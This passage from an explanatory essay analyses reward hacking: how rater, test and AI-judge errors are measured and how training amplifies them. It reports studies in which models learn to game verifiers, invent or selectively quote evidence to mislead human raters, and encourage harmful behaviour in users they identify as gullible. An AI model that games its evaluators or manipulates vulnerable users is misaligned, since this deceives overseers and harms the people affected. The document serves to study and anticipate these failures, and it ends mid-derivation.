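Raters can agree with each other and pass attention checks but still share a mistake that a model could exploit. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark errors in AI-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. As an attention check, the researchers included some responses to the wrong prompt, and the crowdworkers rated these lower more than 97% of the time. The crowdworkers' agreement on whether a text contained factual errors was 0.64, where 1 is perfect, which the researchers considered good.

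Hosking and colleagues then had models write some responses cautiously and others assertively, without showing the crowdworkers these instructions. They carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the difference grew with assertiveness, from 5.3 percentage points for cautious responses to 16.2 for ordinary ones and 22.3 for assertive ones.

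This pattern arises partly because cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, so there were fewer errors to miss. But the crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Tone must therefore also have affected the crowdworkers' judgement. The study's main weakness is that the researchers acted as the experts and had written the instructions that set the tone.

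A model can exploit this mistake without recognising which tasks are exploitable, because it can write assertively on all of them. Assertive responses also tended to get higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Raters have little reason to trust an assertive tone, since *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of only 0.064 between how assertively a model wrote and how certain it was internally. Hosking and colleagues found that a Llama model trained with RLHF was more assertive than a Cohere model at the same rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, since the two models also differed in other ways.

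### Published error rates

Estimates of errors in human preference data vary widely. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used an AI model to re-check random pairs from the test set of HH-RLHF, a public collection of people's choices between AI answers, and judged 18.4% of the labels wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimated that 39% of the labels in the same collection were wrong, and between 1.4% and 48% in several others. Neither estimate comes from expert reviewers, and in the first study, any two of three AI reviewers agreed on only 60% to 68% of the pairs, so these figures are weak evidence of how often people were wrong.

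Audits of software tests have also found serious problems. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. For 9.4% of all tasks, the problem the engineers cited most often was that the tests checked too little, so a model could be rewarded for incomplete work. Many of the other broken tasks had tests that required details the instructions never mentioned, which leads them to reject correct work.

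Datacurve, the company behind a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, tried to measure the error rate on outputs, which is different from the share of broken tasks. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks from each benchmark, collected attempts from ten model configurations and had an AI judge re-check the results. DeepSWE's tests did far better, but Datacurve was auditing its own product, and the AI judge may have made mistakes too.

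| Rater | False acceptances | False rejections | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in SWE-Bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% | VentureBeat |
| Tests in DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% | VentureBeat |
| Rule-based checker, mathematics | 0% | 10.4% | Gupta and Joshi |
| AI judge, mathematics | 33.6% | 16.2% | Gupta and Joshi |
| AI judge, questions about statutes | 3.2% | 15% | *Beyond Case Law* |

The two mathematics raters, a rule-based checker and an AI judge, scored answers to the same problems. The checker rejected some correct answers but never rewarded a wrong one, while the AI judge accepted a third of the wrong answers. Replacing a strict checker with a more flexible AI judge may therefore create an incentive to game the rater where there was little before.

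False rejections in mathematics are unusually easy to prove. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers in ways that could not change their meaning, so any rejection had to be a mistake. Four widely used checkers gave 307,420 verdicts in total, and the share of these answers they accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%, depending on the checker. For one checker, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures on answers in a form it was meant to handle. A model can avoid these rejections by changing its formatting, which does little harm to the user.

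### What an audit misses

An audit can't detect a mistake that its reviewers share with the rater. If the fifteenth-century Church had audited its ratings in Cotra's example, its reviewers would have upheld every reward for saying that the Sun goes round the Earth.

Careful experts can also overlook the same problem. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently screen each task in SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit of 138 tasks that a strong model often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or instructions of 59.4% of them. These roughly 82 tasks, 16% of the whole set, had passed the first screening. The second audit had the advantage of focusing on tasks that a capable model kept failing.

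An audit of ordinary outputs also can't measure errors on outputs the model doesn't yet produce. Datacurve's audit found that DeepSWE's tests accepted only 0.3% of wrong solutions. But when Zhang and colleagues took correct DeepSWE patches and removed one block of changes at a time, at least one incomplete patch received full marks on 36 of 106 tasks. The models in Datacurve's sample had rarely submitted work that was wrong in a way the tests would miss. A model that learned to look for gaps in the tests could submit such work much more often.

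An audit of a model that is still mostly trying to do the task estimates E(T), the average rater error on the task-doing policy's outputs. The reward advantage also depends on E(S), the average rater error on outputs meant to satisfy the rater, which can be far higher. Deliberately flawed outputs give some evidence about E(S), but only for the kinds of flaws the auditors thought to include.

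## Why errors found in training exceed the measured average

Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, including any that the rater wrongly accepts. The average error can therefore rise above the figure measured in an audit, even though the rater stays the same.

Selection alone can push the false-acceptance rate above its measured average. Suppose a model writes 60 good programs and 40 bad ones, and its tests accept all the good ones and 8 of the bad ones. The false-acceptance rate is 8 in 40, or 20%. If training removed every rejected program and changed nothing else, the model would write 60 good programs for every 8 bad ones, and the tests would accept all 8. The false-acceptance rate would rise to 100%, but the share of good programs would also rise, from 60% to 88%. A rising false-acceptance rate is therefore more worrying when the model's true performance is flat or falling.

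### A limit on error after training

The possible rise in error depends on how far training moves the model from its starting point. Let P₀(y) be the probability that the starting model produces output y, P₁(y) the probability that the trained model does, and e(y) the rater's error on y. Multiplying and dividing by P₀(y) turns the trained model's average error into an average over the starting model's outputs:

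average error after training = Σ P₁(y) e(y) = Σ P₀(y) × [P₁(y) / P₀(y)] × e(y)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result in mathematics, limits the average of a product to the product of the two root-mean-squares. To get a root-mean-square, one squares each number, averages the squares and takes the square root. This gives

average error after training ≤ C × root-mean-square error before training

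where C is the root-mean-square of P₁(y) / P₀(y) over the starting model's outputs. C is 1 if the model hasn't changed, and it grows as the model moves away.

Tang, Chen and He (2026) prove this for reward models in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. They call C an amplification factor and write it as √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, a common measure of how much two probability distributions differ. C also grows if the tasks change between the audit and the training. If the trained model produces an output the starting model never would, P₀(y) is zero and the formula sets no limit.

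### How a 1% average can hide a 99% error rate

Suppose a model answers research questions, and 1% of its answers are wrong but supported by an invented citation. The rater accepts 99% of these wrong answers and judges everything else correctly. If each false acceptance raises the score by one point, the average error is about 0.01 points. An audit of 300 answers would include about three with invented citations, and the auditor would correctly report an error rate of about 1%.

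The root-mean-square error is √0.0099, or about 0.1, which is already ten times the average. The table shows what happens if training makes these answers more common.

| Share of answers with an invented citation | Average error | C | Limit on average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (before training) | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.99 | 10.0 | 1.00 |

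Once invented citations are common, the actual error is almost as high as the limit allows. If raters instead made random mistakes on 1% of answers of every kind, the average would stay at 1% whatever the model wrote. An auditor who reports only the average can't distinguish these two cases, but one who reports an error rate for each type of answer can.

A lower average error doesn't solve the problem. If only one answer in 100,000 had an invented citation, an audit of 3,000 answers would probably find none. The root-mean-square error would be about 0.003, but C could reach 316, so the limit would still be about 1. Whether training would make such a rare answer common depends on conditions such as how much extra reward it earns.

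*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this difference between the starting and trained policies. In the paper, a measured reward is a reasonable stand-in for the true one if the two are correlated on the starting policy's behaviour. Such a measured reward can still be wrong by any amount on behaviour that the starting policy rarely or never shows. Reward hacking occurs when training on the measured reward leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start.

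Laidlaw and colleagues studied a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow among human drivers. The true aim is to reduce total commuting time, but the measured reward is average speed. With ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. When the researchers trained the self-driving cars to maximise average speed, this correlation broke down and commutes became longer than before training. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and blood-sugar control, and in RLHF.

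### False acceptances before and after training

Gupta and Joshi point out that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) measured the same AI judges before and after a model trained against them. The model solved school mathematics problems, and each judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. Wang set each judge's pass mark so that the judge accepted 80% of correct solutions at the start, then kept it fixed.

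These are the results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Size of judge (parameters) | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Accuracy on new problems, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 22% → 54% | 61% → 61% |
| 3 billion | 36% → 78% | 61% → 59% |
| 1.5 billion | 56% → 98% | 61% → 43% |

The kind of selection in the programming example can't explain these results, because accuracy did not improve. When Wang instead rewarded the same model for correct answers, accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points, so the training method could teach the task. Many of the accepted mistakes were hard to spot. In one, the model got every earlier step right and then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

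A smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's false-acceptance rate from 16% to 47%. The smaller model's accuracy also stayed flat, but this is weaker evidence of gaming because rewarding correct answers didn't detectably help that model either. Both models were small, and Wang tested them on only one set of problems.

Improving a judge's accuracy on a fixed test can make it easier to exploit. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a small AI judge given extra training to check mathematical answers. It did well on fixed outputs, but when it was used to train another model, its scores drifted away from those of a stronger model that re-checked 1,000 questions at each stage. The model learning from it eventually collapsed. This didn't happen with the same judge before its extra training, or with a simple rule-based checker.

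The error rate can also rise quickly. When Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted near misses in arithmetic, its false-acceptance rate reached nearly 100% after about 50 training steps.

But false acceptances do not always become more common. In Zhang's experiment with small test sets, undeserved reward did not grow even when training ran for 800 steps instead of the original 400. An audit of the untrained model also predicted fairly well which tasks would give undeserved reward, with a correlation of 0.80. This is probably because each small test set accepted particular wrong programs for its own task. The model had no single feature, such as a magic word or a confident tone, that it could learn once and use on every task.

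### Wrong credits in rubric-based training

A rubric requires many separate judgements, and a model can gain from mistakes in any of them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, each with its own list of weighted criteria. An AI judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was those criteria's share of the total weight. Some runs used a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies re-checked the answers, but training did not use the panel's judgements.

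Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues listed the criteria that the judge now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. They then calculated how many of these new credits were wrong:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

| Subject and judge | Wrong credits before training, as a share of all criteria | Exploitation rate during training |
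|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weaker judge | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weaker judge | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, stronger judge | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, stronger judge | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The two columns have different denominators, so training did not cause the whole increase from 10.3% to 39%. For example, if a judge credited 40% of all criteria and 10.3% of all criteria were wrongly credited, about 26% of its credits would be wrong. New credits probably also include many borderline criteria, on which a judge's verdict changes easily.

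The rise from 39% to 65% is better evidence, because both figures use the same definition. It could come from more wrong credits, fewer real improvements, or both, since the panel's scores levelled off while the weaker judge's scores kept rising. Either way, most of the new credits late in training were wrong. The true share could be higher, because a credit counted as wrong only if the whole panel rejected it. But the panel members may share some mistakes with the judges, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once.

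Two further checks support the result. With the weaker judge, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also began near 39% on the medical questions and rose by about 25 points. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with criteria written by doctors, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

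The judges made three main kinds of mistake, each accounting for roughly a third of the wrong credits. They credited a multi-part criterion when the answer met only some of its parts, they assumed the answer made a point that it only implied, or they accepted something on the same general topic in place of the specific point required. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weaker one, but in almost the same proportions, and these proportions barely changed during training. An audit before training could therefore have identified the kinds of mistake the model would later exploit, but could not have predicted how common they would become.

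The stronger judge also could not correct faults in the rubrics. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only about 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or other unwanted content. In medicine, the three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.91 points less concise. An audit that compares the judge with a better judge using the same rubric would miss this error.

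### Tests on human raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the most widely cited evidence that training makes people easier to fool. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer, with the story in front of them, and ten minutes for each program.

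Wen and colleagues calculated the false-acceptance rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a rise in the rate couldn't come from the model correcting its more obvious mistakes.

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs people accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model built from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
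| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the share that was correct barely changed. The trained models had learned to invent or selectively quote evidence for wrong answers, and to write programs that passed simple tests but were harder to read.

Researchers who later examined the code found serious problems with the story experiments. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the training code cut them to fewer than 500, so the model usually lacked the text it needed to work out the right answer. The reward models received none of the story text. When the researchers reran the original setup, the trained model chose the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time, in effect arguing for a guess.

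The critics then repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full stories. Accuracy rose together with the reward, and the gaming disappeared. When they removed the story information again but kept the newer model, accuracy was much lower but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore doesn't explain the whole difference. The critics found that the code had also cut off about 30% of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the tests with people.

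The original study's first author replied that such cuts are common in training software, and that the reward model was meant to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. That describes some raters reasonably well, and debate training is meant to help them by having models point out each other's mistakes. But a model that can't see the story can't earn the reward honestly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can become easier to fool when neither the model nor the reward model can check the facts, but weak evidence about ordinary RLHF.

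### Learning which raters to fool

A mistake that only a few raters make can still be worth exploiting if the model can tell who they are. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot on approval from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users talked about personal problems, and some gave better ratings when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour.

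Even when only 2% of users were "gameable" in this way, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and treat the others normally. It could tell them apart from notes on each user's earlier conversations. The researchers compared its replies to two versions of a user named Mateo, who had shouted at a colleague and snapped at his wife. When the notes described Mateo as independent, the chatbot suggested looking for the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and to blame.

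In a random audit of 300 conversations, about six would involve gameable users. An auditor who found harmful advice in all six would report a rate of 2%, which could look like an occasional mistake. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained chatbot and the original, probably because the tests didn't include the cues that trigger the behaviour.

The notes made gameable users easy to recognize, which may be harder with real users. In further experiments, where half the users were gameable, the chatbot could also learn to recognize them from small differences in a user's first message or from the user's replies, but it sometimes had more trouble telling the two groups apart.

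Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer. The model can therefore exploit only mistakes that earn more reward on average across all raters. If 2% of raters could be fooled but the model couldn't tell which ones, trying to fool everyone would usually lose reward. An AI judge protects less against this exploitation, because its blind spots are more consistent.

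### Learning which outputs a rater will wrongly accept

A model may also learn to predict which bad outputs a rater will accept. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tested this while training a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems. They scored its programs with an incomplete set of tests that had three known weaknesses. Throughout training, they showed the model the same wrong programs and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether it would pass the tests, and why.

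The model began to judge whether programs were correct at about step 27, to predict the test results at about step 47, and to explain how a wrong program could pass at about step 103. By about step 164, at least a quarter of its own programs exploited the tests. The share of its programs that passed the incomplete tests eventually reached 86%, while the share that passed a complete set peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%.

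The model seems to have found some exploits by trial and error and understood them only later. At step 40, its reasoning described 82% of a fixed set of exploiting programs as correct solutions. By step 200, this had fallen to 14%, and in 74% of cases the reasoning described the program as wrong.

Beigi and colleagues combined the three abilities into one score, the share of wrongly accepted programs for which the model clearly showed all three. This score is close to a recognition rate, but it leaves out cases where the model wrongly expects a bad program to pass. It rose from about 15% in an honest model to 77%. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, raising the recognition rate from 50% to 64% was enough to make gaming worthwhile, so a rise this large could matter a great deal.

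The score also predicted later gaming. When the model had a high score but exploited the tests in fewer than 5% of its programs, the share 20 steps later was 37%. When it had a low score but already exploited them in 15% to 30% of its programs, the later share was only 25%. The researchers chose the weaknesses in these programming tasks, and a model might take longer to recognise less obvious ones.

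Finally, Beigi and colleagues switched a model that was already gaming incomplete tests to a complete set of tests. The share of its programs that exploited the tests fell from 40% to 3%, but its recognition score stayed at about 73%. When they brought the incomplete tests back, the model returned to frequent gaming in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. An audit just before the incomplete tests returned would have found very little gaming, even though the model could still recognise most of the cases in which gaming would be rewarded.

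## How large an advantage must be to change what training produces

When satisfying the rater earns more reward than doing the task, training pushes the model towards satisfying the rater. A large enough advantage switches the model from mostly doing the task to mostly satisfying its rater. How large it must be depends on how rarely the model games its rater at the start and on whether training penalizes the model for changing.

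### With a drift penalty

With a drift penalty, the charge for moving away from the starting model, training aims for the highest value of

average reward − β × drift

where the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Drift is usually the average of ln(P₁(y) / P₀(y)) over the trained model's outputs, where P₀ and P₁ are the starting and trained models' probabilities, as before. An output that has become ten times as likely counts for ln 10, or 2.3, in this average.

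*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that does best under this trade-off. For each prompt, the probability of an output is proportional to

P₀(y) × e^(score(y) / β)

Suppose the model can respond in two ways, by gaming the rater or by doing the task. Dividing the expression for gaming by the one for doing the task, and taking logarithms, gives

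log-odds of gaming at the optimum = log-odds of gaming at the start + advantage / β

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero when the two responses are equally likely and negative when gaming is rarer. If the model does the task 10,000 times for every time it games the rater, the log-odds start at −9.21. With an advantage of 0.03, as in the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, the two terms cancel when β is 0.03 / 9.21, or about 0.0033. The best policy mostly games the rater when β is below that value and mostly does the task when β is above it.

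The threshold isn't very sensitive to the starting odds, which are hard to measure. It is 0.0043 at odds of 1,000 to 1 against gaming and 0.0026 at 100,000 to 1.

The formula applies to each prompt separately, so the average advantage can be the wrong number to use. The average is right for a model that takes one approach to all its tasks, such as always reasoning about what the rater will approve before it answers. The penalty then applies to this unusual reasoning on all 1,000 tasks, but the model gains from it on only 50. A model that recognises the 50 exploitable tasks can behave normally on the other 950 and incur no penalty there. It gains 0.6 on each exploitable task, so the threshold there is 0.6 / 9.21, or about 0.065.

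The table shows how often the best policy games the rater in each situation, starting from odds of 10,000 to 1 against.

| Coefficient β | One approach for all tasks (advantage 0.03) | A recognised exploitable case (advantage 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 3.9% |
| 0.05 | 0.02% | 94% |
| 0.01 | 0.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.005 | 3.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.002 | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

A coefficient of 0.01 would therefore stop a model that games indiscriminately but not one that can tell which tasks are exploitable. Recognizing these tasks more reliably increases the model's average advantage and lets it avoid most of the penalty.

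*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when the coefficient is small enough, any advantage in how often the verifier accepts a policy's outputs outweighs the policy's distance from the starting model, however large that distance is.

### Without a penalty

Some developers leave out the penalty. Rad et al. and Zhang set its coefficient to zero in their experiments. With a coefficient of zero, the formula sets no limit on the switch.

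Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analyse a simple version of this case in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies and assume that training changes only how often the model uses each one. They prove that the share of every policy with less than the highest average reward shrinks towards zero. If the mixture contains one task-doing and one rater-satisfying policy, the rater-satisfying policy eventually takes over whether its average reward is higher by 0.03 or 0.0003, though the switch takes longer with the smaller advantage.

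They also built such a mixture by training a real language model with one billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob", with about equal probability. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. After reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. Training had selected between two existing policies, much as the theory assumes. But both policies were common at the start and one of them received no reward in training, so the experiment provides little evidence about small advantages or rare policies.

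The assumption of fixed policies matters too. In practice a model gets better at its task during training, which can shrink the advantage or reverse it. A further experiment by Egashira and colleagues shows this well. They made the verifier that wrongly accepted the word "python" do so only 80% or 50% of the time. Honest work earned about 0.2 at the start and about 0.9 after training, so the approximate advantage of always using the word was:

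| How often the word earns acceptance | Advantage at the start | Advantage over a fully trained honest model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.8 | 0.1 | Accuracy collapsed |
| 80% | 0.6 | −0.1 | Long delay, but no complete collapse |
| 50% | 0.3 | −0.4 | The model didn't exploit the word |

At 80%, one of the models began to collapse but started recovering after about 100 steps. At 50%, the word still had a large advantage at the start, but training didn't favour it, probably because honest work improved quickly enough to remove the advantage first. A temporary advantage therefore has to last long enough for the model to switch.

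### How long the switch takes

In the simplest model of training, the log-odds of gaming rise at a constant rate equal to the advantage. If the starting odds are N to 1 against gaming, the model reaches even odds after

time = ln N / advantage

With N at 10,000 and an advantage of 0.03, this is 9.21 / 0.03, or about 307 units of time. A unit doesn't correspond to a fixed number of training steps because its length depends on the learning rate.

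Ordinary policy gradient, the basic method of making well-scored outputs more likely, is much slower when gaming is rare. A model that seldom games its rater seldom receives the extra reward, so training has few chances to reinforce the behaviour. If w is the share of outputs that game the rater, the log-odds rise at a rate of only

advantage × w × (1 − w)

Adding up the time needed at each level of w gives

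time = (N + 2 ln N − 1/N) / advantage

For the same example, this is about 334,000 units, more than a thousand times as long. The main difference is that the time now grows with N rather than with its logarithm.

| Starting odds against gaming | Constant rate | Ordinary policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 154 | 3,640 |
| 10,000 to 1 | 307 | 334,000 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 461 | 33 million |

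The odds of gaming stay below 1 in 1,000 for about 90% of the 334,000 units. The rise from 1 in 100 to even odds takes only about 1% of the total. A developer who checked for gaming occasionally could see almost none for most of a run, then a rapid switch near the end.

The slower rule comes from how models turn internal scores into probabilities, and some methods correct for this. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that one such correction, the natural gradient, gives the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Under that equation, log-odds change at a constant rate. Rad and colleagues find that the plain form of GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, follows the slower rule. They get the faster rule by penalizing each update for moving the model away from its immediately previous version. The drift penalty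 above instead compares the model with its starting point.

Real training fits neither formula exactly. A large network doesn't learn each behaviour separately, so a habit rewarded on common tasks can make gaming more likely on rare ones. Training also samples a limited number of outputs. Rad and colleagues sampled eight programs for each of 10,239 tasks and went through the tasks twice, for a total of about 164,000 programs. A behaviour with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 would appear about 16 times in the whole run. A behaviour that never appears can't earn reward. When Egashira and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, the model never wrote "python" during training, and it improved as if the verifier were accurate.

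Once a rare behaviour does appear, the size of its advantage can matter less than one would expect. In the formula Gupta and Joshi give, GRPO adjusts each answer's score by subtracting the group's average and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose seven answers in a group of eight earn the same score and the eighth earns more by gaming the rater. Its adjusted score is √7, or about 2.65, whether it earned 0.6 more than the others or 0.006 more. If the honest answers' scores also differ, a gain of 0.006 is nearly lost among those differences. Some versions of the algorithm leave out the division, so the size of the gain matters again.

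How often the starting model uses a trigger phrase can also decide the outcome, as two of the three-word triggers that Egashira and colleagues tested suggest. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the starting model's outputs and "let me verify" in 5.9%. Outputs with either phrase were worse than average by almost the same amount. When "reason step by" was the trigger, the model learned to repeat its instructions without answering, and its accuracy ended at 2%. When "let me verify" was the trigger, the model stopped using the phrase and reached 89% accuracy. These were single runs with different phrases, so frequency may not explain the whole difference, but the researchers found the same general pattern across 51 phrases.

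### A rater that is right on average

The two-policy model above also explains a rule that Rad and colleagues published in January 2026. The rule uses J, the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Learning succeeds when J is positive and reverses when J is negative. In the model, wrong outputs have an advantage of −J over correct ones, so they disappear in the first case and replace the correct ones in the second.

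Their Python experiments used a model with three billion parameters. The researchers reversed some of the tests' verdicts at random and ran each setting five times. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training. After training, it solved 20.8% with no reversed verdicts and 18.6% when J was 0.7. When J was zero, it learned almost nothing and solved 13.4%. With J only slightly lower, at −0.1, it lost nearly all its ability and solved 0.2%.

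Rad and colleagues summarise their theory as "rate, not fate", meaning that random mistakes change how fast a model learns but not its final result. At a J of 0.5, training should take about twice as long. Their experiments support the claim about direction better than the claim about the final result, because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when accuracy was still lower at lower values of J.

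With a drift penalty, the equations give a stable mixture of correct and wrong outputs. Wrong outputs end up rarer than at the start if J is positive and more common if J is negative. Even a very weak penalty keeps correct outputs from disappearing, though their share can become tiny.

The theory assumes that the verifier accepts every kind of wrong answer equally often. That assumption holds for random reversals, but it hides the danger from predictable errors. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct, 57% are wrong in ordinary ways and 3% are wrong and contain invented citations. The verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers, 5% of the ordinary wrong ones and 99% of those with invented citations. Overall, it accepts only 9.7% of wrong answers, so J is about 0.80, which looks very safe.

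If the log-odds between each pair of answer types change at a constant rate, training goes as follows:

| Time | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Invented citation | J on current answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 57% | 3% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 88% | 2% | 10% | 0.05 |
| 30 | 47% | 0% | 53% | −0.09 |
| 60 | 6% | 0% | 94% | −0.09 |

Accuracy more than doubles at first, because training removes the ordinary wrong answers. Most of the wrong answers that remain have invented citations, and the verifier accepts these answers slightly more often than correct ones. J then turns negative and accuracy falls, although the verifier never changes.

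Rad and colleagues allow error rates to change during training. In this example, J always gives the right direction for the current moment, but its value at the start doesn't predict how training ends. A developer would need a separate acceptance rate for each kind of wrong answer to predict that.

A kind of wrong answer can take over even when the verifier accepts it no more often than correct work. Some honest attempts fail, so the relevant comparison is between gaming and all honest attempts, including the failed ones. The "python" verifier made few mistakes at the start, so J began close to 1, but the word still took over.

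### A preregistered test with leaky test suites

In July 2026, Zhang published a comparison of small and large test sets. It was preregistered, meaning Zhang fixed the main questions and the standards for answering them before seeing the results. It used 250 tasks and five runs for each group. The small test sets are "leaky" because some wrong programs pass them.

Zhang asked whether the leaky tests would lower the model's accuracy on new tasks by at least 1.5 percentage points. They did not. The measured drop was the 0.20 points reported earlier, and the upper limit of its confidence interval was 0.75. A small drop is still possible, because five runs per group can't reliably detect one below 1.5 points.

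The overall share of rewarded programs that were false acceptances also barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last, a difference that chance could easily explain. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other families of models, and the share stayed flat in one and fell in the other. The theory of Rad and colleagues predicts a fall, since these tests still accept correct programs much more often than wrong ones. The 800-step runs mentioned earlier used those two families, but the evidence is weaker for one of them, where the experiment would have missed a rise of four percentage points about 63% of the time.

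The averages combine tasks that differ widely. Before training, Zhang flagged 77 of the 250 tasks as leaky by checking programs that the untrained model wrote. On these tasks, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false acceptances, compared with 2.1% on the rest. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the larger test set, so training in those groups encouraged only false acceptances.

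The earlier estimate that about half of the false acceptances had real bugs is less certain than the main result because Zhang revised the rules for identifying bugs several times. The revisions lowered the figure from 69% to 48%, making the finding less dramatic. The figures for the other two families were 45% and 63%.

It is unclear whether this reward did lasting damage. In the main family, the models trained on leaky tests improved 1.6 points less on new leaky tasks. In the second family, they improved 1.4 points more.

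The bugs didn't spread partly because a wrong program that passed earned the same score as a correct program in the same group, so training didn't directly favor the wrong one. The bugs also had little in common. On the task with the largest lasting group of false acceptances, all 55 definitely wrong programs were different.

### When wrongly accepted outputs gain on correct ones

Equal pay doesn't always keep false acceptances from growing. In September 2026, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived the exact condition for their share to rise when a model trains on a verifier's verdicts. They sort the model's outputs into correct, wrongly accepted and rejected. For each group, they find the change in the model's parameters that raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. Call these changes c, w and r. If q is the share of accepted outputs that are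 wrong, q grows when

(w − c) · (c − r) + q × |w − c|² > 0

The dot between the first two brackets denotes a dot product, which is positive when two changes point partly in the same direction and negative when they point partly in opposite directions.

Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage. The change c − r favours correct outputs over rejected ones, and w − c favours wrongly accepted outputs over correct ones. The term is positive when learning to avoid rejection also favours wrongly accepted outputs over correct ones. Suppose the verifier for the shop owner's program rejects anything that doesn't print a table. Training then teaches the model to print tables. A program that guesses the unclear dates always prints a complete table, so learning to print tables may also favour guessing over listing the unclear dates separately.

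The second term is the hack bias. Wrongly accepted outputs also earn reward, so they supply part of the push in training, and that part grows with q. The squared length |w − c|² measures how much the parameter changes that favour wrongly accepted outputs differ from those that favour correct ones. The hack bias is never negative, and it increases with q if everything else stays the same, so growth in the share can encourage more growth.

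In the simplest case, a model has one possible output of each type, with a separate parameter for each. The first term is then −1 and the squared length is 2, so the condition becomes

−1 + 2q > 0

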